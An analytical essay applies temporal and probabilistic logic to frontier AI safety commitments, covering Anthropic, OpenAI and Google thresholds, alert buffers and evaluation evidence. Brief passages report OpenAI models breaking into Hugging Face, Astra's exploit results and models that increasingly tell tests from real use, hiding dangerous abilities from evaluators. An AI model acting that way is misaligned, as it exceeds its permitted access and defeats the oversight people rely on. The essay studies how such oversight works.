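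The Code also requires a company to send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved an incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Because there is no deadline for resolving the incident, the final report might never fall due, but the company must keep sending updates for as long as the incident is unresolved.

SB 53 also sets a regular reporting interval. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The state can hold a developer to the schedule it specifies, but the only limit on the developer's choice is that the schedule be "reasonable".

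### "Promptly" and "regularly"

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code replaces those words with numbers of days. Under Anthropic's policy, the company will "promptly" investigate staff reports of possible violations, and "promptly" notify its board if it finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. A reader of the policy would have to replace "promptly" with a number of days, as the Code does for "without undue delay".

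Logicians have a "promptly" of their own. In "From Liveness to Promptness" (2009), Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi studied an operator that requires some fixed limit on the wait without specifying it. For a single history, the idea is:

∃d G (reported → F≤d investigated)

Suppose a company investigates its first report after one week, the second after two, the third after three, and so on without end. It investigates every report eventually, but no single limit d covers them all, so it violates this formula. No finite record could prove the violation, because some d would always be large enough to cover the delays so far. The English word "promptly" is stricter than the formula, because the wait must also be short by ordinary standards.

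The surrounding text sometimes indicates how soon "promptly" requires action. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on all reports of possible violations, substantiated or not. It also promises to notify the board promptly of serious cases. That promise would add nothing if it allowed a three-month wait, so "promptly" must mean sooner than that.

"Regularly" is harder to interpret than "promptly". Anthropic will regularly brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust and regularly review how it carries out its own policy. "Promptly" limits the delay after a particular event, and most people have some idea of how long it should take to open an investigation. "Regularly" suggests fairly even gaps between events but doesn't indicate their length, and even leap years, which are usually four years apart, are regular. The briefings cover plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, so a reader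 could argue for at least one per report and therefore one every six months. The policy gives no similar basis for working out how often the internal review should happen. Its next item is a review by an outside party "on approximately an annual basis", which is also vague but causes much less trouble, since people could disagree about whether 14 months is approximately a year but not about whether three years is.

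## Capability and risk as claims about what could happen

The formulas so far describe only the history that actually happens, but capability thresholds also depend on what could happen. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is above Anthropic's threshold even if no amateur ever asks for help. Suppose a new statement, *helped*, is true in any month in which the invented company's model helps someone make a weapon. *Helped* could be false in all twelve months without changing any entry in the column for *above*.

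### Some courses, every course and the actual course

Branching time treats the future as a tree in which many courses of events, called histories, are possible from the present moment. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL), in which E means "on some possible course" and A means "on every possible course". F means "eventually", so EF p means that some possible course leads to p.

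Suppose three courses of events are possible after the release in month 8: nobody asks for help with a weapon, someone asks and a filter blocks the answer, or someone asks and gets help. EF helped is true and AF helped is false. F helped, without E or A, is true only if the third course happens.

Lamport's "'Sometime' Is Sometimes 'Not Never'" (1980) compares the two phrases in its title. They are equivalent on a single history, where p happens sometime exactly when it is false that p never happens (F p = ¬G ¬p). On a tree, they differ. "Not never" becomes ¬AG ¬p, which is equivalent to EF p and means only that p might happen, while "sometime" becomes AF p, which means that p will happen whatever course events take.

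Lamport recommended single histories for reasoning about concurrent programs, where an engineer wants to know what the program will do. He thought trees suited nondeterministic programs, such as a search that succeeds if any of its possible courses finds an answer. Emerson and Joseph Halpern replied in "'Sometimes' and 'Not Never' Revisited" (1986) with CTL*, a logic that combines the two approaches. They argued that designers sometimes need to require that an alternative course exists, a requirement that a formula about single histories can't express.

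If-then commitments need the combination, because the trigger concerns what could happen and the duty concerns what does happen:

G (EF helped → safeguarded)

At every moment of the actual history, safeguards are in place if some possible course of events from that moment leads to the model helping with a weapon. The drafter still has to decide which courses count as possible. A company that tested its model with the filters on might find no course that leads to such help, conclude that the model was below the threshold, and remove the filters as unnecessary. The possible courses therefore have to include some in which the filters are off.

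### How often a model must succeed

Taken literally, EF is very easy to satisfy. A language model usually writes by drawing one short piece of text after another at random, and nearly every piece has some chance of coming next, so even a small, old model could write out a working weapon design by luck. But people who say that a model "can" do something mean that it succeeds reasonably often when someone competent tries to get it to.

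Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson added probabilities to branching time in "A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability" (1994). They wanted to express requirements such as a 98% probability that a service follows a request within two seconds. In their probabilistic temporal logic, a threshold could require at least a 10% chance that a team with the model builds the weapon within 300 days:

P≥0.1 (F≤300 built)

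None of the three companies' frameworks defines its weapons thresholds with a success rate like this. A limit on cost can similarly exclude models that rarely succeed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models can meet the research-automation threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. A model that needed a million attempts for each useful result would be too expensive to qualify.

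### One success and many failures

A single run in which the model does p proves EF p. To disprove it, someone has to show that no possible run leads to p, and a test in which the model fails to do p covers only one run. Engineers can often check every possible run of a chip design with a model checker, a program that works through every state the chip can reach. Nobody can do the same for a language model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word prompts, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

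This contrast is less sharp when a threshold specifies a success rate. One success might be luck, although luck is a poor explanation for success at a long and intricate task. Failures also become more informative. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time. This result applies only to the prompts and tools that the tester used, and even a 0.5% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try a thousand times.

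Leaving basic techniques out of an evaluation can hide an ability the model has, but it is unlikely to make the model look more capable than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked such techniques, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

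Testers can also run out of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish the bound. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for estimating what a model can't do, but it would be least reliable if progress suddenly sped up, which is when the estimate would matter most.

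Missing evidence can even be recorded as a negative result. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. Months of public use can cover far more courses of events than a laboratory test, but they reveal only what users try and choose to report.

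Anthropic has had trouble showing that its models lack a capability. From October 2024, its policy required a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of a fixed list of tests. In February 2026, the company wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By then it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it decided that the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the duty to report no longer depended on proving that a model lacked the capability.

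### Clauses that compare histories

Some clauses are about how much a model increases the risk of harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" through a company's products or stolen weights. OpenAI's High threshold concerns a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

The claim that a model makes harm more likely compares what happens with the model to what would happen without it, so a single history is not enough to determine whether the claim is true. If a group uses a model and succeeds in making a weapon, it might have succeeded without the model, and if it fails, the model might still have raised its chances from 1% to 20%.

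Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider developed a general theory of such requirements in "Hyperproperties" (2010). Each history satisfies or violates an ordinary requirement by itself, whereas a hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of histories. One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs, which a single slow run doesn't necessarily violate. Another is noninterference, the requirement that secret information not affect what the public sees. To find a violation, a tester can run a simple system twice with different secrets and identical public inputs, then compare the public outputs, each of which may look normal by itself. EF p is also a requirement on a set of histories, since it is true if at least one possible history contains p.

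Two runs can expose a violation of noninterference in a deterministic system, but showing that a model makes an outcome "more likely" takes many runs, including some without the model. Suppose 40 teams attempt a harmless stand-in for weapons work with a model's help, and 12 succeed. If 2 of 40 similar teams succeed without the model, the model probably helped a great deal. If 10 succeed without it, the trial gives little reason to think the model helped at all. A tester without a control group couldn't tell these two cases apart.

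Even with good data, "significantly" needs a scale. A model that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to three in a million triples it but adds only two in a million. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether to use the ratio or the difference. For very rare events the two can lead to opposite conclusions, and for very severe ones even a small difference may matter.

Some comparisons can't have a control group. Nobody can run a second copy of Anthropic through 2026 without AI to see how fast its research would have gone. If a threshold depends on that comparison, someone has to estimate the speed of research without AI.

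### Three wordings of Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has revised its research-automation threshold twice since February 2026, largely because of this comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point where, in the company's judgement, one of its models could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one.

After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold, which means fitting three ordinary years of efficiency gains into one.

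*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to efficiency gains. In a simple model where labour and computing power count equally, each contributing its square root, tripling the pace of these gains without more computing power takes nine times the labour (3²). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the necessary speed-up at four to nine times when the acceleration began, whereas a speed-up of two would have been enough on the productivity reading. Cotra's estimate rises to perhaps ten times by November 2026, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last.

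The first wording had other gaps. Progress was uneven from 2018 to 2024, and "could compress" describes a possible course of events, so a model might have met the test before anyone used it for research. But the dates gave the baseline a great advantage, because the period was over and AI had contributed relatively little to research during it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the reading about capabilities and replaced the dated baseline. The threshold was now met if Anthropic would "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, and if automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Replacing all its researchers became a separate way to meet the threshold. On its website, Anthropic called the changes to the policy minor and said they did not significantly alter its substance, but the policy's changelog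 acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

Under version 3.1, steady progress could count as twice as fast as it would have been without AI, if research was becoming harder and AI was exactly offsetting the slowdown. Version 3.4 addresses this case by also requiring double the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over an extended period without significant AI contributions. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". The table applies the speed comparisons to three invented cases, with progress in points per year.

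| Case | Pace now | Expected pace without AI | Fastest pace before AI contributed | Double under 3.1 | Double under 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds research up | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| AI and extra staff both speed research up | 20 | 12 | 10 | No | No |

Anthropic excludes the middle case because steady progress may well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". That describes the threshold's purpose fairly, but a company in the middle case relies on AI for half its progress, and its staff may understand less and less of how that progress happens. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, as Zinner reports, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI speeds up its work. A company could therefore need closer oversight of its research without crossing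 the threshold.

The last case shows that version 3.4 is still ambiguous. If "the rate we'd expect" without AI accounts for the extra staff, the company fails the speed test, because 20 is less than twice 12. But on that reading, any progress above the expected rate is already due to AI, so Anthropic would hardly need its separate condition that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling. That condition makes more sense if the expected rate is projected from the older trend, in which case the baseline would be 10 and the company would pass.

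In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something measurable. Estimates from the following months support this. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version it considered an overall figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

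METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the causes simply add up, this is the last case in the table, where the pace is 20 and would be 12 without AI.

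With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic had leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by mid-July. Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even access to that evidence might not settle it, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations".

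### Risk per year and risk ever

A claim that a risk is low also needs to specify a time period. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.6% over ten years and about 63% over a century.

With time measured in years, two promises that both mention 1% can look alike in probabilistic temporal logic:

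Each year: G P≤0.01 (F≤1 catastrophe)

The decade: P≤0.01 (F≤10 catastrophe)

Under the first promise, the chance of a catastrophe within the next year is never more than 1%, which allows a risk of 9.6% over the decade. The second promise limits the risk for the whole decade to 1%. If the risk were the same each year, a company would have to hold it to about 0.1% a year to keep the second promise.

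Over an unlimited period, any constant yearly risk, however small, makes the chance that the catastrophe eventually happens 100%. The chance of its *ever* happening stays low only if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all years is just under 2%. A company that expects its safeguards to keep improving could reasonably accept a yearly risk now that it could not accept permanently, but it should then state how fast it expects the risk to fall.

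Anthropic requires each Risk Report to assess the overall level of risk, but its policy doesn't set the period the assessment must cover. The three to six months until the next report would be too short, because a model released or stolen in that time can do harm long afterwards. The model's lifetime would be a better period, although stolen weights may remain usable indefinitely. Risks also add up across models. If a company released ten models and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, each might pass as low-risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%.

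Ten years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company's yearly risk is low. If the yearly risk is 1%, the company has about a 90% chance of such a record. If it is 5%, which few people would call low, the chance is still about 60%.

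## Crossing a threshold and finding that it has been crossed

In the invented history, the model gains the dangerous ability in month 3. The company begins to suspect this in month 5, confirms it in month 6 and has safeguards working in month 7. Whether the safeguards are late depends on which of the first three dates starts the duty.

### Three triggers

A duty can begin when the model is above the threshold, when the company has determined that it is, or when the company can't rule it out. The last column of the table assumes that safeguards must be in place in every month the trigger holds.

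| Trigger | Comes true | Wait for safeguards | Months in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *above* | Month 3 | Four months | 3 to 6, and 10 |
| *determined* | Month 6 | One month | 6 and 10 |
| *unexcluded* | Month 5 | Two months | 5, 6 and 10 |

If the company had promised safeguards within two months of the trigger first coming true, it would be two months late under *above*, a month early under *determined* and just in time under *unexcluded*.

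The case for using *above* as the trigger is that the danger depends on whether the model is above the threshold. A thief who stole the weights in month 4 would have a dangerous model, whatever the company believed at the time. This trigger also gives a company no reason to avoid checking, because the promise applies whether or not the company knows. But staff can't act on a crossing that nobody has noticed, so a company can break the promise without knowing it.

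Staff can act on a determination because they know which day the duty began, and an outsider can ask to see the document. But the duty does not begin until the company makes the determination. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, and OpenAI has never publicly named it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Some critics thought the breach met the definition of Critical, but OpenAI later called Astra the first model it was designating at that level. Switching off a worrying model without classifying it may be sensible, but it means that a duty triggered by a determination never began for that model.

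With *unexcluded* as the trigger, the duty applies while there is doubt about whether the threshold has been crossed. This gives the company a reason to test well, because only good tests can lift the duty, whereas under *determined* a company can delay the duty by testing badly. The drawback is that harmless models get safeguards too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and Anthropic warns that its filters against weapons misuse may sometimes block legitimate questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early and leave society exposed by waiting for proof.

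### When a company is confident and wrong

Since Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), logicians have written K p for "the agent knows that p". A company that can't rule out p doesn't know that p is false, which is ¬K¬p. Nobody can know something false, so if the model is above the threshold, the company can't know that it isn't:

above → ¬K¬above

If companies ruled out a dangerous capability only when they knew the model lacked it, *unexcluded* would therefore become true no later than *above*. In the invented history, *unexcluded* becomes true two months after *above*, because the company wrongly believes in months 3 and 4 that the model is safe. The trigger protects the public only when the company has doubts. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

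A drafter can reduce this problem by specifying what counts as doubt. "We have reason to suspect that the model is above the threshold" requires some evidence of danger, while "We have not shown that the model is well below the threshold" is true of any untested model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, used the second, stricter approach. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Models not notably more capable than the last fully assessed one needed no further testing, so the burden fell mainly on new and stronger models. If the company in the invented history had adopted this rule and tested nothing before month 5, its duty would have begun in month 1.

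### Where to set the alert

A company learns about its models late, but it can still keep a promise triggered by *above* if it acts early enough. Suppose that one score measures the dangerous ability and that the capability threshold is 100. The company tests its model at regular intervals and needs time to install safeguards after a test shows they are needed. It must therefore start installing them at a lower score, the alert threshold.

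The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert threshold. The company does nothing until the next test, then spends time installing safeguards, and the model improves throughout. The alert threshold has to leave room for all of that improvement:

alert threshold = capability threshold − growth rate × (interval between evaluations + time to install safeguards)

With growth of 6 points a month and two months to install safeguards, the results are:

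Quarterly checks: 100 − 6 × (3 + 2) = 70

Half-yearly checks: 100 − 6 × (6 + 2) = 52

Suppose the company checks quarterly and the model scores 69 in January, just below the alert level of 70. In April it scores 87 and the company starts work on the safeguards. By June, when they are ready, the model is at 99. If the company had used the same alert level but checked only every six months, the model would have scored 105 in July and reached 117 by September, when the safeguards were ready. The model would have spent nearly three months above the threshold without them.

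Testing less often can be just as safe if the company installs safeguards earlier. Under half-yearly checks, a model that scores exactly 52 has safeguards two months later, at 64, which is six months before it needs them. Under quarterly checks, the company is never more than three months early. The formula leaves out the time it takes to run and interpret the tests. If that takes a month, each alert threshold has to be 6 points lower.

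Pausing development allows a higher alert threshold. If development stops when the alert sounds, and the model gains no capability while the company installs safeguards, the threshold only has to allow for the interval between checks. It can then be 82 for quarterly checks and 64 for half-yearly ones.

When a test result reaches the alert threshold, the company must have safeguards in place within two months. With time measured in months, this duty is G (alert → F≤2 safeguarded), where *alert* is true when a test result reaches that threshold. Meeting this duty depends only on test results and the company's own actions. If the company tests on schedule, keeps the safeguards running and is right about growth, it will have safeguards whenever the model is above the capability threshold, without needing to know the exact day of the crossing.

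### What a jump does

The formula assumes steady growth. If a model scores 69 in January and a new training method adds 40 points in February, it reaches 109, but the company won't find out until April and won't have safeguards until June. To leave room for such a jump on top of ordinary growth, the alert threshold would have to be 30. Almost every model might then trigger the alert, and the company would do better to keep the safeguards on permanently.

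Large jumps between models do happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. On another test, with 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal systems, Sol solved 1 and Astra solved 10. If a company had set its alert at 5 of those targets and its capability threshold at 10, Sol would have triggered no alert and Astra would have reached both levels at once.

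These figures compare finished models, so a company that tests during training might see some of the steps in between. A score can also jump while the underlying ability grows smoothly, if many of the tasks are about equally hard and the model becomes able to do them at about the same time. Either way, someone who relies on the formula needs evidence about how fast the score can rise. An average over past years isn't enough, because the alert has to work in the worst interval.

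### Google's alerts and Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Taken literally, Google's alert thresholds allow only for the time until the next full assessment, not for the time needed to install safeguards. On the invented scale, the quarterly alert would be at 82 instead of 70. This may be enough for misuse safeguards, because Google needs them only for external release and can delay the release until they are ready. Protection against theft is harder to postpone, because the weights can be stolen as soon as Google has trained them. Google does plan to apply some safeguards, "where appropriate", before a model reaches a Critical level.

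Google may adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small. Likewise, under the formula, the quarterly alert would have to fall from 70 to 40 if growth doubled to 12 points a month. But Google may also revise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable.

Moving an alert threshold after a model reaches it can be justified, even though it sounds like cheating. The test may have proved much easier than the dangerous task, or the company may have learned to install safeguards in two weeks. An honest revision changes one of the inputs to the formula. If the only new fact is that a model has reached the threshold, the company has no good reason to move it.

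The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a numerical buffer. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for its warning tests to go off while the dangerous level was still a sixfold increase away. A model that came just short of triggering the warning at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next. This left a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for training to continue during the tests. Anthropic didn't need to leave room for installing safeguards, because it would pause training if they weren't ready. It would also test every three months, since better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a new training run.

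That policy also allowed Anthropic to revise a warning that had gone off, but on stricter terms than Google's. If the safeguards weren't ready, training had to stop first. If Anthropic then found that the test had been too cautious, it would build new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to a model's weights, and consider deleting them, if the model had already passed the dangerous level.

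The sixfold buffer was the weak point. In October 2024, in the review that also disclosed a three-day overrun, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Its methods could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Predicting what a model will be able to do with six times as much computing power is much harder than measuring how much has been used. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

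The new version of the policy dropped the number and asked for informal estimates. This was more honest than keeping a figure that nobody could establish, but it made the policy harder to criticise, because readers can't check "sufficiently far below" the way they could check that six was larger than four.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a generally less capable model, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but Anthropic decided to start implementing the protections because later models might. Anthropic therefore did not have to delay Opus 4 to put them in place.

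Anthropic described the decision as proactive and noted that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model needed it. But it also said in the announcement that the policy *required* the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, the policy required the protections. Users got the same protections either way, but whether they were required could affect when Anthropic may remove them.

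Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. On the invented scale, if the alert threshold is 70, a model that scores 85 has not surpassed 100 but isn't sufficiently far below it either. The announcement would allow Anthropic to remove the protections from such a model, while the policy would still require them. The policy's test is better for deciding both when the duty begins and when it ends, because otherwise the condition that ends the duty could be true on the day the duty begins.

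When Anthropic acted as though a model had crossed one threshold, the policy also required it to confirm that the model didn't need the next level of protection. Anthropic did this for Opus 4. Without this check, a company could keep saying "we can't rule out the first threshold" about a model that was far beyond it.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and wondered whether this meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its original commitment. The distinction can matter, because a company may treat a model as dangerous for one promise and as unproven for another. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define tests for the next level before training ASL-3 models. That duty began when a model triggered the warning tests, so later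 calling the model "provisionally" ASL-3 would not have avoided it. But Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies, not only Anthropic, released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to take over the whole job of a remote junior researcher. It admitted in the same statement that it was finding this threshold harder to rule out with confidence.

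Version 2.2 of the policy, which was still in force, required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, or else act as though it had crossed. "Does not cross" is a weaker claim. If a company finds a threshold harder to rule out with each new model, its models are probably getting closer to it, and at some point the company can no longer honestly say it has shown that a model is far enough below.

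Under the policy, Anthropic would consider both of its research thresholds ruled out for a model that could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was a good alert threshold because the tasks were concrete and well short of a researcher's whole job. Anthropic also aimed to have met its ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by the time a model reached this point. But an alert threshold like this is reassuring only until a model reaches it. Once models could do the tasks, Anthropic had to judge directly how far they were from the research thresholds, and it used subjective assessments to do so.

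If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, under its earlier promise to cover new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That condition is easier to apply than the threshold because Anthropic can test two models side by side but can't test a model against a hypothetical junior researcher. The determination still mattered because the written case had to show that the risks were acceptable, whereas a risk report can conclude that they aren't.

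Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic will consider the research threshold met "if we determine" that its models or its rate of progress satisfy the tests. This makes the determination part of the threshold itself, so a model can't be above the threshold without Anthropic's knowledge. If Anthropic makes the determination late, the threshold is also met late, and the delay no longer counts as a period without safeguards. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no such clause and still depend on what the systems can do.

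### Astra

OpenAI's Astra went through both stages, suspicion and finding, within a month. The table gives OpenAI's public position on each date in 2026 and what the company had done by then.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Safeguards and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Isolated test environments, tighter network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights; monitoring of all agentic use, including training and tests; a pause in work below the new standard |
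| 18 August | May be Critical | Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools; many workloads still paused; largest reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Large reinforcement learning run restarted under the new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Stronger refusals, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions; advanced cyber work limited to testers at first |
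| 3 September | Critical | Public release |

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that tests over "the past few days" and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI later dated this determination to 7 August itself, a discrepancy that would matter only for a deadline measured in hours. The positive finding came 25 days after the announcement.

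Most of the protective work came before that finding. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it had already restarted the large training run and believed the safeguards were good enough for release. If it had waited for the finding before tightening its controls, staff could have spent those 25 days working under weaker controls with a model that probably already had the ability. However, August was not a clean test of the *unexcluded* trigger, because OpenAI had already paused training and begun hardening its systems in response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI might have done some of this work even without doubts about Astra.

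It's unclear how much of the August response was compulsory. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The halt clause covers only models already at the Critical level, but the safeguards clause also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A model that may already be Critical is not quite the same as one forecast to become Critical, but it would be odd to require safeguards against a future danger and not against a suspected present one, so Axios's account is the sensible reading.

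The order of events also mattered for the halt clause. OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the Critical finding. If the finding had come first, OpenAI would have had to show that it had specified adequate safeguards before restarting. It probably could have, given the requirements it had just written, but it would have found the question harder to avoid.

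OpenAI still had to use judgement to find that Astra had crossed the threshold. One half of the definition requires working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". According to the system card, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A company that preferred to stay at "cannot rule out" could have cited Irregular's result and asked whether one browser and one operating system count as "many". Deciding against its own interest was easier for OpenAI once it had the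 safeguards.

In biology, OpenAI described one model, Astra, in both ways. In its summary of the results, OpenAI says it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. In the detailed section, it concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" because the model passed three of four indicative thresholds, although two of those tests may have become too easy. OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The safeguards are the same under both descriptions. But if the studies cleared Astra, OpenAI could simply end a precaution, whereas it would have to withdraw a determination and explain the error.

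For Critical biological capability, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical, because it fell short of preliminary thresholds on all four current tests. One test asks a model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function. The threshold is 0.60, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, and Astra's best score was 0.40. The formula for alert thresholds can be applied here by counting in models instead of months. Suppose that each new model gains another 0.10, that OpenAI tests every model, and that it needs the time between two models to build stronger safeguards:

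0.60 − 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.40

Astra would have narrowly set off the alert. On another of the four tests, which involves packaging genes in a virus shell, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, so there was no growth to extrapolate. Two models are too few for a reliable growth rate, and the protein test is only a proxy for the dangerous ability. But it would be reasonable to respond to such an alert by starting early on safeguards for the next model, even while the finding about Astra remains negative.

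## What a record of events can show

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's handling of Astra comes from dated announcements. They can use a record like that to work out whether a company has kept some of its promises so far. They would need a different method and much more information to prove that it will keep them in the future.

### Proving a design and checking a record

Model checking starts from a precise description of a system. A program works through every course of events that the description allows, and either confirms that all of them satisfy a requirement or finds one that doesn't. Runtime verification examines only the course of events that has actually happened so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, points out that this method needs no description of the system, so it also works on a black box. It usually takes far less computation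 too, but it doesn't show what the system might have done instead.

Nobody has a complete description of a company, because its managers can overrule a procedure or invent a new one overnight, but small parts of a company can be described completely. If Google's software refused to release a model without an electronic signature from the governance body, engineers could model-check the software and show that no sequence of commands releases a model without the signature. The proof would not cover an administrator who copies the weights onto a drive. For nearly everything else a company does, an observer has to rely on the record of events.

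A record is also a poor basis for predicting that a pattern will continue. If a system with finitely many states returns to exactly the same state, it can repeat the steps in between forever. Bauer and colleagues warn against using this reasoning in runtime verification, because a record usually covers only a few features of the system. A company that has tested, reviewed and released three models in the same way may seem to be repeating a cycle, but the record leaves out its finances and its competitors' plans, and either could change what it does with the fourth.

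### True, false and undecided

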